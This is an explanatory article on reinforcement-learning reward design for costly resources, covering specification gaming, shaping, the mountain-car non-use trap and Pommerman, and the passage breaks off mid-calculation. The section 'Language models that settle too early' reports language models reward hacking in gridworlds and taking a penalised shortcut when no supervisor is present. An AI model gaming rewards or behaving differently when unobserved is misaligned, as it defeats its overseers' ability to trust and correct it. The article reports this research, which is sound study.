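# Reward design for conditional resource use: teaching a reinforcement-learning agent to spend a costly resource only when it is worth it

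## Why it is hard to reward spending only when it is worthwhile

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward that measures its success. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. Agents have learned to play Go and cool data centres, and the same methods now train language models.

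Many reinforcement-learning agents control a costly resource. A simulated car burns fuel, a player in a video game lays a bomb that may kill them, and a language model can reason for thousands of words before it answers. Using the resource helps in some situations and is useless or harmful in others, so the designer wants the agent to use it only when it helps.

Simple rewards often fail to teach an agent to spend a resource only when it is worthwhile. Some agents overuse the resource, spending it at every opportunity. Others never spend it, so they never collect the experience that would show when spending is worthwhile (the non-use trap). Still others hoard the resource, acquiring or keeping it for its own sake when using it or doing something else would be better.

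### States, policies and action values

A small invented example reproduces most of these failures. A robot patrols a warehouse with a fire extinguisher. On each step, a fire breaks out with 10% probability, regardless of what the robot did before, and lasts only for that step. The robot either sprays or does nothing, and receives one of four rewards.

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Spray | −1 | −3 |
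| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here whether something is burning. An agent may observe all or only part of the state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and the rule may involve chance ("spray half the time").

The return is the total reward over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting matters a good deal for anything an agent might save for later. Knox calculates in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward 23 seconds away keeps a tenth of its value, and one a minute away keeps almost none.

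An action value, Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. This return includes immediate and later rewards, so it already accounts for any penalty or lost reward that results from the action. The agent should therefore spend when Q(s, spend) exceeds Q(s, not spend).

Comparing the robot's two actions is easy because the extinguisher never runs out (for now) and fires start regardless of what the robot does. Expected future rewards are therefore the same after either action and cancel out of the comparison. Spraying earns 9 more than doing nothing when there is a fire and 3 less when there isn't. The best policy sprays only when there is a fire, and it earns an average of 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 per step.

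### When the reward is wrong

A designer who worries that the robot will spray too rarely might add a bonus for every spray. A bonus of up to 3 doesn't change the best policy. With a bonus above 3, spraying an empty aisle earns more than leaving it alone, so the best policy is always to spray. A designer who worries about waste might instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each spray. With a penalty above 9, putting out a fire earns less than letting it burn, so the best policy is never to spray.

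The designer has some room for error between those limits. But a flat bonus or cost changes both columns of the table by the same amount, so it cannot teach the robot to tell the two cases apart. The robot learns the difference from the −10 and the −3, which are assigned to outcomes. Knox gives designers similar advice: "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

A proxy reward stands in for what the designer wants but can differ from it. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent satisfies the literal terms of such a reward without achieving the intended result. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers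 added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and the agent circled through the same blocks repeatedly without finishing the race.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy and a true reward as hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. With a spray bonus of 4, a policy of always spraying earns 1.2 per step under the proxy and −2.8 under the true reward, while the right policy earns 0.3 and −0.1. This pair is hackable because the proxy ranks always spraying higher and the true reward ranks it lower.

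With a bonus of 2, the best policy is still the right one, but the ranking of the inferior policies flips. Always spraying now earns −0.8 a step and never spraying earns −1.0, although always spraying is much worse by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that such reversals are nearly unavoidable. Across all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This standard is deliberately strict, since a designer may not care how a reward ranks two bad policies. That ranking matters when the agent cannot carry out the best policy or has not found it yet.

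Designers can catch the cruder errors before training by computing the returns of a few behaviours whose correct ranking they already know. Knox and co-workers did this for published work on autonomous driving, comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return, typically because the reward for progress outweighed the penalty for the collision. For a costly resource, the equivalent check is to compare the returns of always spending, never spending and following the intended policy.

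### When the agent cannot see the need

With the original rewards but no camera, the robot can't tell a fire from an empty aisle, so it can only choose how often to spray. Always spraying earns an average of 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.8 per step, while never spraying earns 0.1 × (−10) = −1.0. Any mix of the two earns an average in between. The robot therefore does best by never spraying, even though the reward is correct and the robot has made no mistake.

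Adjusting the reward does not help this robot. A bonus above 1.8 only switches it from never spraying to always spraying, which makes the outcome worse by 1.8 a step. A bonus of 2, which did the sighted robot no harm, therefore causes that loss here. Only information can improve this robot's result from −1.0 to −0.1 a step, a gain of 0.9.

The robot can benefit from imperfect information. If p is the probability of fire given what the robot observes, spraying has an expected gain of 9p and an expected loss of 3(1 − p), so it is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 0.25. Suppose an alarm sounds in 90% of fires and on 10% of the steps without one. The chance of a fire is one half when the alarm sounds and about 1% when it is silent, so the robot should spray only when it sounds. A robot that does this earns −0.46 a step, recovering more than half of the reward it loses when it has no information about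 fires.

Context encoding means giving the agent, or the reward function, the variables that distinguish one situation from another. Sometimes a variable is no longer visible when the agent has to decide, as when the robot smelled smoke two steps ago, and the agent then needs memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) explains that an agent that observes only part of the state has to act on a summary of everything it has observed so far, and has to learn what to keep in that summary.

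### When learning suppresses the action

With the camera restored, the right policy is available again, but at the start of training the robot's neural network has not yet learned which images contain a fire, so it treats them all much the same. Averaged over all images, spraying changes the reward by 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.8. The common training methods make actions more likely if they turned out better than average and less likely if they turned out worse, so they make spraying less likely everywhere, including in fires.

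The decline in spraying reinforces itself, because a robot that sprays less often has fewer successes to learn from. A robot that sprays half the time puts out about 50 of the 100 fires it meets in a thousand steps. Once the probability of spraying has fallen to 1%, it puts out about one, and that single success is the only evidence from which the network could learn that fires are different. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) trace a wider class of stalls in learning to the same cause, which is that an agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from next.

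Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analysed how training suppresses actions that work in only a few places, such as descending a staircase. Their theorem applies when the action is worse than some alternative in every state the agent has visited so far, and the network's representations of those states overlap with its representation of the state where the action is needed. Each training step then lowers the action's probability in that state too, before the agent has ever been there. After T steps the probability is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is a running sum that grows with the learning rate and the overlap.

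In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of choosing "descend" on a staircase started at about 0.023, fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed under 0.01 for more than 100 million. The agents recovered late and finished behind agents that had been barred from impossible actions during training, scoring 43.9 points against 45.6 with the strongest network design. The robot's situation is milder in one respect, since it meets fires from the beginning and they push it towards spending, but that push is outweighed, 0.9 to 2.7.

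One remedy is to change how the network represents states. Zabounidis and colleagues trained the shared part of the network to predict whether each action could work in the present state. For the robot, this would mean training it to recognise fires, separately from the reward. Together with a filter that blocked impossible actions during training, this prediction task cut the correlation between the network's representations of the two kinds of state from about 0.8 to 0.4. When the researchers removed the filter, agents trained with both scored 43.2, while agents trained with the filter alone fell to −0.9.

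The experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues comes closer to testing a resource whose use is penalized. Their agents had to find an invisible path across a grid by probing, and each step off the path sent them back to the start. Without any penalty, agents with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. The researchers then subtracted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, while success earned a full point. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the best policy stayed the same. But the success rate fell to zero for all six network designs. Instead of probing, the agents moved around on known safe squares until time ran out, which is the non-use trap with probing as the resource.

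Two bonuses for novel observations undid the collapse, though one was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty. It seems the bonus only had to keep the agents moving, not exceed the penalty. A similar penalty caused no collapse in a second task, which required remembering a cue in a corridor. The researchers attribute this to the agents having nowhere to sit still without a penalty.

Agents usually explore by taking occasional random actions, but this helps little when the useful action lowers reward at first and raises it only later. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) explains that an agent that weighs only immediate benefit has no reason to accept a penalty for a step whose value lies in what it could learn afterwards, and is unlikely ever to find the best policy. The extinguisher's benefit is immediate, so the robot needs less help exploring. A temporary bonus of 2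 raises the average effect of spraying from −1.8 to +0.2, and because the bonus is below 3, the right policy remains the best one for a robot that can see.

### Scarcity and the price of a resource

So far the extinguisher has never run out. Suppose now that it has one charge left, that using it has no downside except losing the charge, and that only today and tomorrow matter. A fire burning today will do 4 points of damage if the robot doesn't put it out. A fire tomorrow, if there is one, would do 10. The robot has to decide whether to use the charge today or save it.

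Whether the robot should put out today's fire depends on how likely tomorrow's fire is. If the probability is 0.5, the expected loss from having no charge tomorrow is 0.5 × 10 = 5. That is more than the 4 lost by letting today's fire burn, so the robot should let it burn. If the probability is 0.3, the expected loss is 3, so the robot should put today's fire out. The break-even probability is 0.4.

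Economists call the 5 or the 3 a shadow price. The price of a resource is the future return lost by having one unit less of it. In general, let V(k) be the return the robot can expect from the next step onwards with k charges in stock. The two action values are

Q(spend) = reward now if spent + γV(k − 1)

Q(save) = reward now if saved + γV(k)

and the first exceeds the second exactly when the immediate gain from spending is greater than γ(V(k) − V(k − 1)). The right-hand side is the price.

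The value of saving a charge changes with the forecast, as shown above, and with the stock. If the robot has two charges and there will be at most one fire tomorrow, saving the second charge is worth nothing. No constant penalty for spraying can match these changes. A robot with a fixed penalty of 5 per spray decides correctly when tomorrow's risk is 0.5, but it wrongly lets today's fire burn when the risk is 0.3 or when it has two charges.

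An agent that observes its stock and the forecast, and learns accurate action values, needs no added penalty for spending, because those values already include the future reward it gives up. Adding a penalty for the same loss counts it twice. At a risk of 0.3, the robot would compare a gain of 4 with a loss of 6, made up of 3 for the lost charge and 3 for the penalty, so it would hoard the charge. An explicit penalty makes sense when the agent cannot observe or learn the future effects of spending. Designers can sometimes calculate the penalty from a budget, as programmes do when their health workers can make only a limited number of calls.

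Discounting has the opposite effect by making the value of a saved charge too low. If each step is one day and γ is below 0.8, the later reward of 5 is discounted to less than 4, and the robot spends a charge it should keep.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

When an agent learns too slowly, designers often use reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning on top of the reward for the result. The spray bonus was a crude example. In a famous example from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduces the problem to a row of positions in which each move has a reward of −1. If each move forward also earns a bonus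 of 3, moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds to each move from state s to state s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

the discount times the next potential, minus the current one. In Klassen's row, a potential that rises by 3 with each position still pays 3 for a move forward, but it charges 3 for the move back. The round trip now loses 2, as it did before shaping.

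The general proof is a matter of adding up. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards come to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate potentials cancel. If γ^T Φ(s_T) is zero, shaping changes the return of every policy from that starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Each action value Q(s, a) likewise becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the values of spending and not spending, and the criterion gives the same answer as before.

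Conversely, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that no other form of added reward, apart from a simple rescaling of the whole reward, preserves the best policy in every possible environment. Other forms can be harmless in a particular environment, as the spray bonus of 2 was, but the designer has to know enough about that environment to check.

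*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes potential-based shaping as a loan in which each step adds some potential to the agent's reward and the next step subtracts it. No step follows the final one to subtract its potential, so the potential of every final state has to be zero. When shaping does change the best policy, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) attributes the change to the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T), which depends on where the episode stopped.

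The last charge illustrates both the rule and the exception. Suppose there is no discounting and tomorrow's fire has probability 0.3, so the robot should use the charge today. To discourage waste, the designer considers three ways of attaching 2 points to a charge in stock.

| Added reward | Return if used today | Return if saved | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | −4.0 | Use |
| Potential of 2 per charge, zero at the end | −5.0 | −6.0 | Use |
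| Potential of 2 per charge, not reset at the end | −5.0 | −4.6 | Save |
| Payment of 2 for each day that ends with the charge in stock | −3.0 | −0.6 | Save |

With a proper potential, a robot that spends the charge loses 2 points that day, as it could under an action cost. A robot that saves the charge also loses 2 points, by the next day at the latest, when the potential drops to zero, so the gap between the choices remains 1 point. Without that reset, a robot that ends with an unused charge keeps its 2 points. This happens 70% of the time, so saving gains 1.4 points on average, which is enough to make it the better-rewarded choice.

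The daily bonus is the most damaging because nothing later cancels it. Any bonus above about 0.6 a day reverses the decision here, and a smaller one would do so over a longer episode, since it accumulates with every step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that repeated bonuses in general can favour longer episodes and delay the ending. Rewards for holding stock are a common cause of hoarding.

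Discounting makes the difference even larger. A potential of 2 on a charge adds 2γ − 2 to the reward on each step that the robot holds the charge without using it, which is −0.02 at γ = 0.99. The potential therefore slightly penalizes holding a charge, while the daily reward encourages it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but it does not ensure that the agent finds that policy. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents that could see only part of their surroundings to cross a small grid through a single gap in a line of wall or lava. The guarantee still applies to these agents, because the potentials cancel along every path regardless of what the agent can see.

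The agents first received a bonus for getting closer to the goal in a straight line, with no deduction for moving away. Stepping back and forth could earn about as much as reaching the goal, and none of 20 runs learned the task. Most runs learned when the same distance signal was given in potential-based form, but it did not help agents at the lava, where the straight line often leads away from the gap. With a potential based on the shortest walkable route, agents reached the goal in 93% of final trials, compared with 76% without shaping.

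Resetting the potential to zero at the end of each episode had the side effect of rewarding the agent for stepping into lava. The potentials were negative and rose towards zero at the goal, but lava also ends an episode, so stepping into it raised the potential to zero and gave the agent an immediate reward. The shaping rewards balance out over a whole episode, and dying is never the best policy. Early in training, however, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping.

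How much shaping helps therefore depends on the choice of potential. Bahrpeyma notes that for simple learners that keep a table of action values, adding the potential is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of at zero. A good potential is thus a good first guess at the value of each state, and the ideal potential is the true value. For the robot, tomorrow's potential would be the damage it should expect from then on, counted as a negative number. This would be 0 if it still has the charge, and −5 or −3, depending on the forecast, if it does not. Spending the charge then lowers today's reward by exactly what the charge is worth, 5 or 3, so the robot can decide correctly by looking at today alone. This loss is not counted twice, because the next step adds the same amount back. However, a designer who knew these values would have little need to train the robot.

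### Telling the failures apart

A robot that never sprays may have a wrong reward, too little information, or a training process that never reached a good policy. Its behavior looks the same in all three cases. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. But Skalse and colleagues note that learning can also fail. They describe it as a well-known issue that agents settle on policies that are suboptimal even under the reward they were given, and they framed their test of hackability partly with that in mind.

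Comparing the returns of the robot's policy and the intended one under the training reward usually shows why the robot isn't behaving as intended. With an action cost of 10, never spraying earns −1.0 a step and the intended policy earns −1.1, so the robot has learned what the reward favors, and the reward needs to be changed. If the intended policy earns more, the designer needs to check whether the robot could carry it out with its sensors and memory, which the blind robot could not. If the robot could, and the intended policy would earn −0.1 while the robot earns −1.0, the problem is in the learning. More than one cause may be present, and a bad reward can go unnoticed for a long time if the agent has stopped exploring.

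Designers seldom follow these steps. Knox reports that 22 of 24 expert practitioners he and his colleagues surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error, changing it until the agent behaved as they wanted. This is risky with a costly resource. If a robot never sprays because its network has not yet learned to recognise fires, a designer may raise the spray bonus to 4 and see the robot start spraying. Once the network has learned, the bonus will keep the robot spraying empty aisles. Knox recommends keeping the shaping terms in a separate function and plotting the true return beside the shaped one during training. In this case the shaped return would rise from −1.0 to 1.2 a step while the true return fell to −2.8.

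## A car that pays for fuel and learns to stay still

The continuous mountain car is a small simulation in which agents often fall into the non-use trap. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right. It has to rock back and forth, gaining height with each swing, to reach the goal at the top. The agent observes the car's position and velocity, which is all it needs.

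On each step the agent chooses a push a, from −1 (full power to the left) to 1 (full power to the right). Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the simulation's current documentation, gives the resulting change in velocity as

0.0015a − 0.0025 cos(3x),

where x is the car's position. The first term is the engine and the second is gravity. Between x = −0.31 and x = 0.31, gravity is stronger than the engine at full power. The car starts at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4, and the goal is at 0.45, so it can only cross the steep stretch if it arrives there with enough speed.

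Each push costs 0.1a², and reaching the goal earns 100. An episode ends at the goal or after 999 steps.

### What an episode earns

| Behaviour | Fuel cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Push at random, miss the goal | 33.3 | −33.3 |
| Push at full power, miss the goal | 99.9 | −99.9 |
| Push at full power, arrive on step 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Push at full power, arrive on step 999 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

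The second row assumes that all pushes from −1 to 1 are equally likely, so the average of a² is one third, which gives 999 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 33.3. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) reports measured returns of about −30 for two slightly different kinds of random pushing.

Trained agents can score higher than any row of the table. One example is *PPO Agent playing MountainCarContinuous-v0* from sb3, a library of standard learning algorithms. It averages 94.57 points, so it loses about 5.4 to fuel.

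The last row shows that even the most wasteful climb possible earns slightly more than standing still. The reward is therefore sound, and an agent that stands still has failed to find the best policy under it. But discounting narrows the margin. With γ = 0.99, a car climbing at full power has to reach the goal within about 240 steps to earn more than it would by doing nothing.

### How the trap closes

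An untrained agent pushes more or less at random and usually misses the goal, for a return of around −30. If it halves every push, it still misses the goal, but the fuel penalty falls to a quarter, from 33.3 to 8.3. Until the agent reaches the goal, all its experience therefore favours gentler pushes, which make it even less likely to get there. The car ends up at rest with a return of 0, where any small push uses fuel and gains nothing.

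The Gym wiki's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, an early description of the simulation, warns that an agent that is slow to find the goal "will figure out that it is better not to move" and will then have no chance of succeeding.

An occasional lucky climb may not stop the car from learning to stay still. Random pushing would have to succeed in between a quarter and a third of episodes to match standing still on average. The problem also depends on there being no penalty for waiting. According to the wiki, most published versions of the task reward the car for arriving quickly. When every step carries the same penalty whether or not the car pushes, the car avoids no penalty by standing still.

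In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) call the fuel-charging reward deceptive. They tested DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains two neural networks together, a critic that estimates the value of actions and an actor that learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. DDPG reached the goal within 50,000 steps in only 22% of 1,000 trials when random noise was added to its actions, and in 42% when noise was added to the actor's parameters instead.

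Agents can stay stuck even after they find the reward. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, studied an agent that only had to take one tiny step to the left along a line. Although 10% of its actions were random, about 1% of runs never learned to do this. Every run that found the reward in the first 50 steps succeeded, but only 87% of those that had not found it after 1,600 steps did. In the failed runs, the critic gave the same value to every action near the actor's current choice, so the actor had no signal for which way to change. Showing the agent perfect behaviour later in training did not help. This toy problem has no action cost. In the mountain car, the cost presumably makes things worse because it pushes the actor's output towards zero.

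### Exploring without counting the cost

One remedy is to let the agent explore before the reward influences it. Colas and co-workers used a method that ignores the reward. It tries random policies and records what each one does, such as how far the car travels and how much energy it uses. It then picks arbitrary outcomes as targets and modifies whichever stored policy came closest. The car first reached the top after about 3,800 steps on average, or roughly four full episodes, usually while the policies were still essentially random. The hill is therefore easy to climb, and the task is hard to learn because of the fuel penalty.

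A policy with fixed random parameters always responds the same way to a given position and velocity. If it happens to push in the direction the car is already moving, it will keep doing so and build up a swing, whereas independent random pushes mostly cancel out.

The experiment by Hollenstein and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained DDPG and two related algorithms with two kinds of action noise. Gaussian noise is drawn independently at each step, while Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise drifts from its previous value, so a push in one direction tends to last. Before training, agents earned almost the same returns with either kind. During training, only the agents with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise solved the task.

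An agent that explores well must still learn a good policy from what it finds. Colas and colleagues gave DDPG the experience their exploration method had gathered. On the mountain car, this combination did slightly better than DDPG alone, but worse than keeping the best policy found during exploration. On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged cheetah run, it scored 5,740, against 4,961 for DDPG alone and 2,105 for exploration alone.

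### Charging for fuel later

A designer can also leave out the fuel penalty at first. Failed climbs then earn 0, the same as standing still, so the agent has no reason to push less while it searches for the goal.

Walking robots have the same problem as the car. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a four-legged robot could learn to ignore its commanded speed and stand still, because this kept several penalties low. The designers multiplied the penalties by a factor that started at zero and rose slowly to one, so the robot first learned to follow the command in any way it could and then refined its gait.

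Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested this approach more widely. Their reward was

(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward,

where the behaviour reward covered things like effort and jerky motion. They kept w at zero until the task reward levelled off, then raised it gradually to its final value. The agent stored the two rewards separately, so it could recalculate the reward for old experience as w changed. With a final w of 0.25, success on four robot-arm tasks rose from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a mobile robot, averaged over several weights, it rose from 52.4% to 65.8%.

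The exact time of the switch mattered little once the agent had learned the task. But with a final w of 0.75, success on the arm tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the delay. Delaying a cost changes what the agent learns first but not the final reward. If the task isn't worth doing under that reward, the agent has good reason to abandon it.

An agent may also unlearn a task when designers introduce a penalty for using a resource. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found this with simulated pedestrians. After a switch to minimizing energy, the pedestrians kept their earlier performance only if the reward included a potential term or the designers removed discounting. Some of the others went back to standing still, as one would expect if discounting shrinks the distant reward for arriving much more than the immediate penalty for walking.

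Penalizing energy use only late in training gave the best results in every scenario except one, in which pedestrians had to deal with a moving car. In that scenario, pedestrians trained first with a simple penalty for speeding learned to dash in front of the car, and penalizing energy use from the beginning worked better.

### Starting nearer the goal

Starting episodes closer to the goal makes early success more likely without changing the reward. Suppose the mountain car starts at rest at x = 0.4, just below the goal. Full power takes it to the top in 12 steps, for a return of 98.8, so the agent's early experience includes pushes that lead to a net gain. It can then learn to reach this region from further down the hill.

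*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) automates the process. Training begins close to the goal, and short random walks from previous starting points generate new ones further away. The method keeps extending from starting points where the agent succeeds sometimes but not yet reliably. *Backplay* (2018) instead takes a single demonstration and moves the starting point backwards along it. The demonstration need not be very good, since the trained agent can outperform it.

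Both methods require placing the agent in the chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but often difficult with a physical robot. Backplay also requires that someone has already solved the task once. Neither method removes the fuel cost, so the agent learns to climb and to save fuel at the same time.

### When the fuel can run out

The mountain car loses reward when it uses fuel, but its supply is unlimited. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*, studied resources that agents cannot replenish during an episode. They added the remaining amount to the state the agent observes.

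In the electric version of the mountain car, a push of strength a uses 0.1a² units of battery charge. The battery starts with 12 units, about twice what a trained agent needs. The agent receives no penalty for using charge along the way. Reaching the goal earns 100, plus up to 100 more in proportion to the charge left, so an agent that uses 6 units earns 150. Standing still and trying but failing both earn 0, which removes the original incentive to stop pushing. However, exploration can end too soon, because full power drains the battery in 120 steps and the episode ends when the battery is empty.

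The problem is clearer in a delivery version, where the car carries ten units of goods, can unload up to one per step, and earns 100 for each unit unloaded at the top. Standard agents learned to reach the top but had usually emptied the car by then. PPO, a widely used algorithm, ran out of goods after about 20 steps on average. An agent with an ordinary exploration bonus, which rewarded it for surprising observations, ran out after about 26.

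Wang and colleagues changed the bonus to depend on the remaining stock. Their agent receives the task reward plus

β × (I + α)/(I_max + α) × b.

Here b measures surprise, meaning how badly a model the agent is learning predicted what happened next. I is the remaining stock, I_max is the initial stock, and β scales the bonus. The constant α controls how much the stock matters. In the delivery tasks, α was a quarter of the initial stock, so the same surprise earned five times as much with a full load as with no load. This gave the agent a reason to explore before unloading, and its goods lasted about 118 steps.

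The researchers tested the bonus on nine tasks in which a car, a simulated cheetah or a four-legged "ant" had limited electricity, limited goods or both. It clearly outperformed the alternatives on several. The largest gain came when the ant had to deliver goods to an unknown location. With the new bonus, the ant reached an average return of 11.13 after 100,000 steps. After a million steps, it had reached 1.25 with the ordinary surprise bonus and 5.65 with the best alternative, which subtracted a penalty for consumption. A successful delivery earned 100, so even with the new bonus, the ant was delivering in only about one episode in nine after 100,000 steps.

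Multiplying surprise by the stock was important. When the researchers instead added a separate reward for the remaining stock, the ant struggled to do better than random actions. A separate reward rewards the agent for keeping its goods even when it discovers nothing, much like the daily reward that made the warehouse robot hoard its last charge. The multiplied bonus gives nothing extra for a full load unless the agent also finds something new. However, it is not potential-based, so it is not guaranteed in general to leave the best policy unchanged.

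### Language models that settle too early

A mountain-car agent gets stuck because it knows nothing about the hill, but a more capable agent can also get stuck by finding an acceptable strategy almost immediately. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* using the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments from 2017 that they converted to text. In some of these, the agent receives only an observed reward, which is a proxy for a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants.

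They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the environments. The training method, GRPO, runs several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt uses the same poor strategy, there is no better one to reinforce.

The closest parallel to the mountain car is Island Navigation, where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water and loses a point per step. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. They seemed not to distinguish it from the goal, since both end the episode, and ending quickly loses fewer points than wandering. The reward is again sound, with a best score of about 45. One run of the largest model came close, but other runs did not. Stopping early reduces the penalty here because the agent loses points for time, whereas the car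 loses them only for pushing.

In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. The trained models instead stepped on and off a single arrow, which earned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models about 22 points of observed reward and almost no hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure to explore, but the reward also looks faulty. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task and earned 24 points of observed reward. That is only about 2 points more than stepping on and off one arrow, so an agent that explored better would still have little reason to switch to laps.

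In a third environment, Absent Supervisor, the agent is penalized for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The agent earns more by taking the shortcut when unsupervised, so this gap also comes from the reward. Training worked well in the fourth environment, which tests whether agents cope with a changed layout.

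Several changes to training failed to fix the problems. Judging individual steps instead of whole attempts led to the same strategies, as did showing the model ten past steps instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor. None of these changes postponed the step penalty or moved the starting point nearer the goal.

The researchers also rewarded randomness in the models' choice of words. A small bonus made no difference in the three environments where the models were failing, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. The researchers suggest that the models needed to keep to a different course of action for many steps, and that small variations in wording do not produce this. Independent random pushes failed on the mountain car for much the same reason.

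## Bombs in Pommerman, needed to win and likely to kill their owner

Pommerman is a research version of the video game Bomberman. Four players start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board and try to blow each other up. The mountain car stood still because its reward function penalized fuel use. Pommerman has no such penalty for placing a bomb, but the bomb may kill the player that placed it.

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which a player, on each turn, moves one cell up, down, left or right, stays put, or lays a bomb. Each player starts with ammunition for one bomb and gets it back when the bomb explodes, ten steps later. The flames at first reach one cell in each direction, killing players and destroying wooden walls, while other walls are indestructible. Half of the wooden walls hide power-ups, which let a player carry more bombs, make larger explosions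 or kick bombs.

Wooden walls block every path between the players at the start, so a player needs bombs both to reach its opponents and to kill them. Players get a reward only at the end of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The game ends in a draw after 800 steps, and the reward for a draw is 0 in some experiments and −1 in others. Players compete alone in the free-for-all game or in two teams of two. In the team game, they see only the cells around them.

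The danger a bomb poses to its owner matters much more than the spent ammunition, which comes back in ten steps. Resnick and co-workers warned that agents tend to settle on never bombing, and found that two standard algorithms could not learn the game without shaped rewards and very large batches of experience.

### How often a bomb kills its owner

*On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) calculates the danger a bomb poses to the agent that laid it when that agent moves at random, as most agents do when training begins. The calculation assumes the agent is standing on a bomb it has just laid. For the next nine steps, it chooses with equal probability among the four moves and staying put, while everything else on the board stays still.

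This gives 5^9 equally likely sequences of actions. To count those ending in a given cell, the researchers worked forward one step at a time. For each of the five actions, they counted the sequences at step t − 1 that the action would bring into the cell, then added the five counts to get the number for step t. Dividing that number by 5^t gives the probability of being in the cell, and adding the probabilities for all cells in the flames gives the chance of death.

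On a typical starting board, the four players had chances of 38%, 38%, 39% and 46% of being killed by their own bombs. In the middle of an empty board, the chance was only 16%. Walls increase the danger because an agent that walks into one stays where it is, often next to the bomb. The worst example is a corridor with a powerful bomb at one end. The agent must run the length of the corridor and out of the line of fire without wasting a step, and only one of the 5^9 = 1,953,125 possible action sequences does this.

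An agent has to survive more than one bomb, and if each kills it with probability x, it survives k bombs with probability (1 − x)^k. Gao and colleagues consider it fairly common to need eight bombs to clear a path to an opponent. With x = 0.4, the chance of surviving all eight is 0.6^8, or 1.7%. With x = 0.16, it is still only 25%. These estimates are rough because each explosion can remove walls and make the next bomb less dangerous.

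These odds are bad enough to make bombing a mistake for an agent that cannot dodge. Suppose a draw earns 0 and, generously, that an agent always wins if it survives eight bombs. If p is its chance of surviving each one, its expected return is

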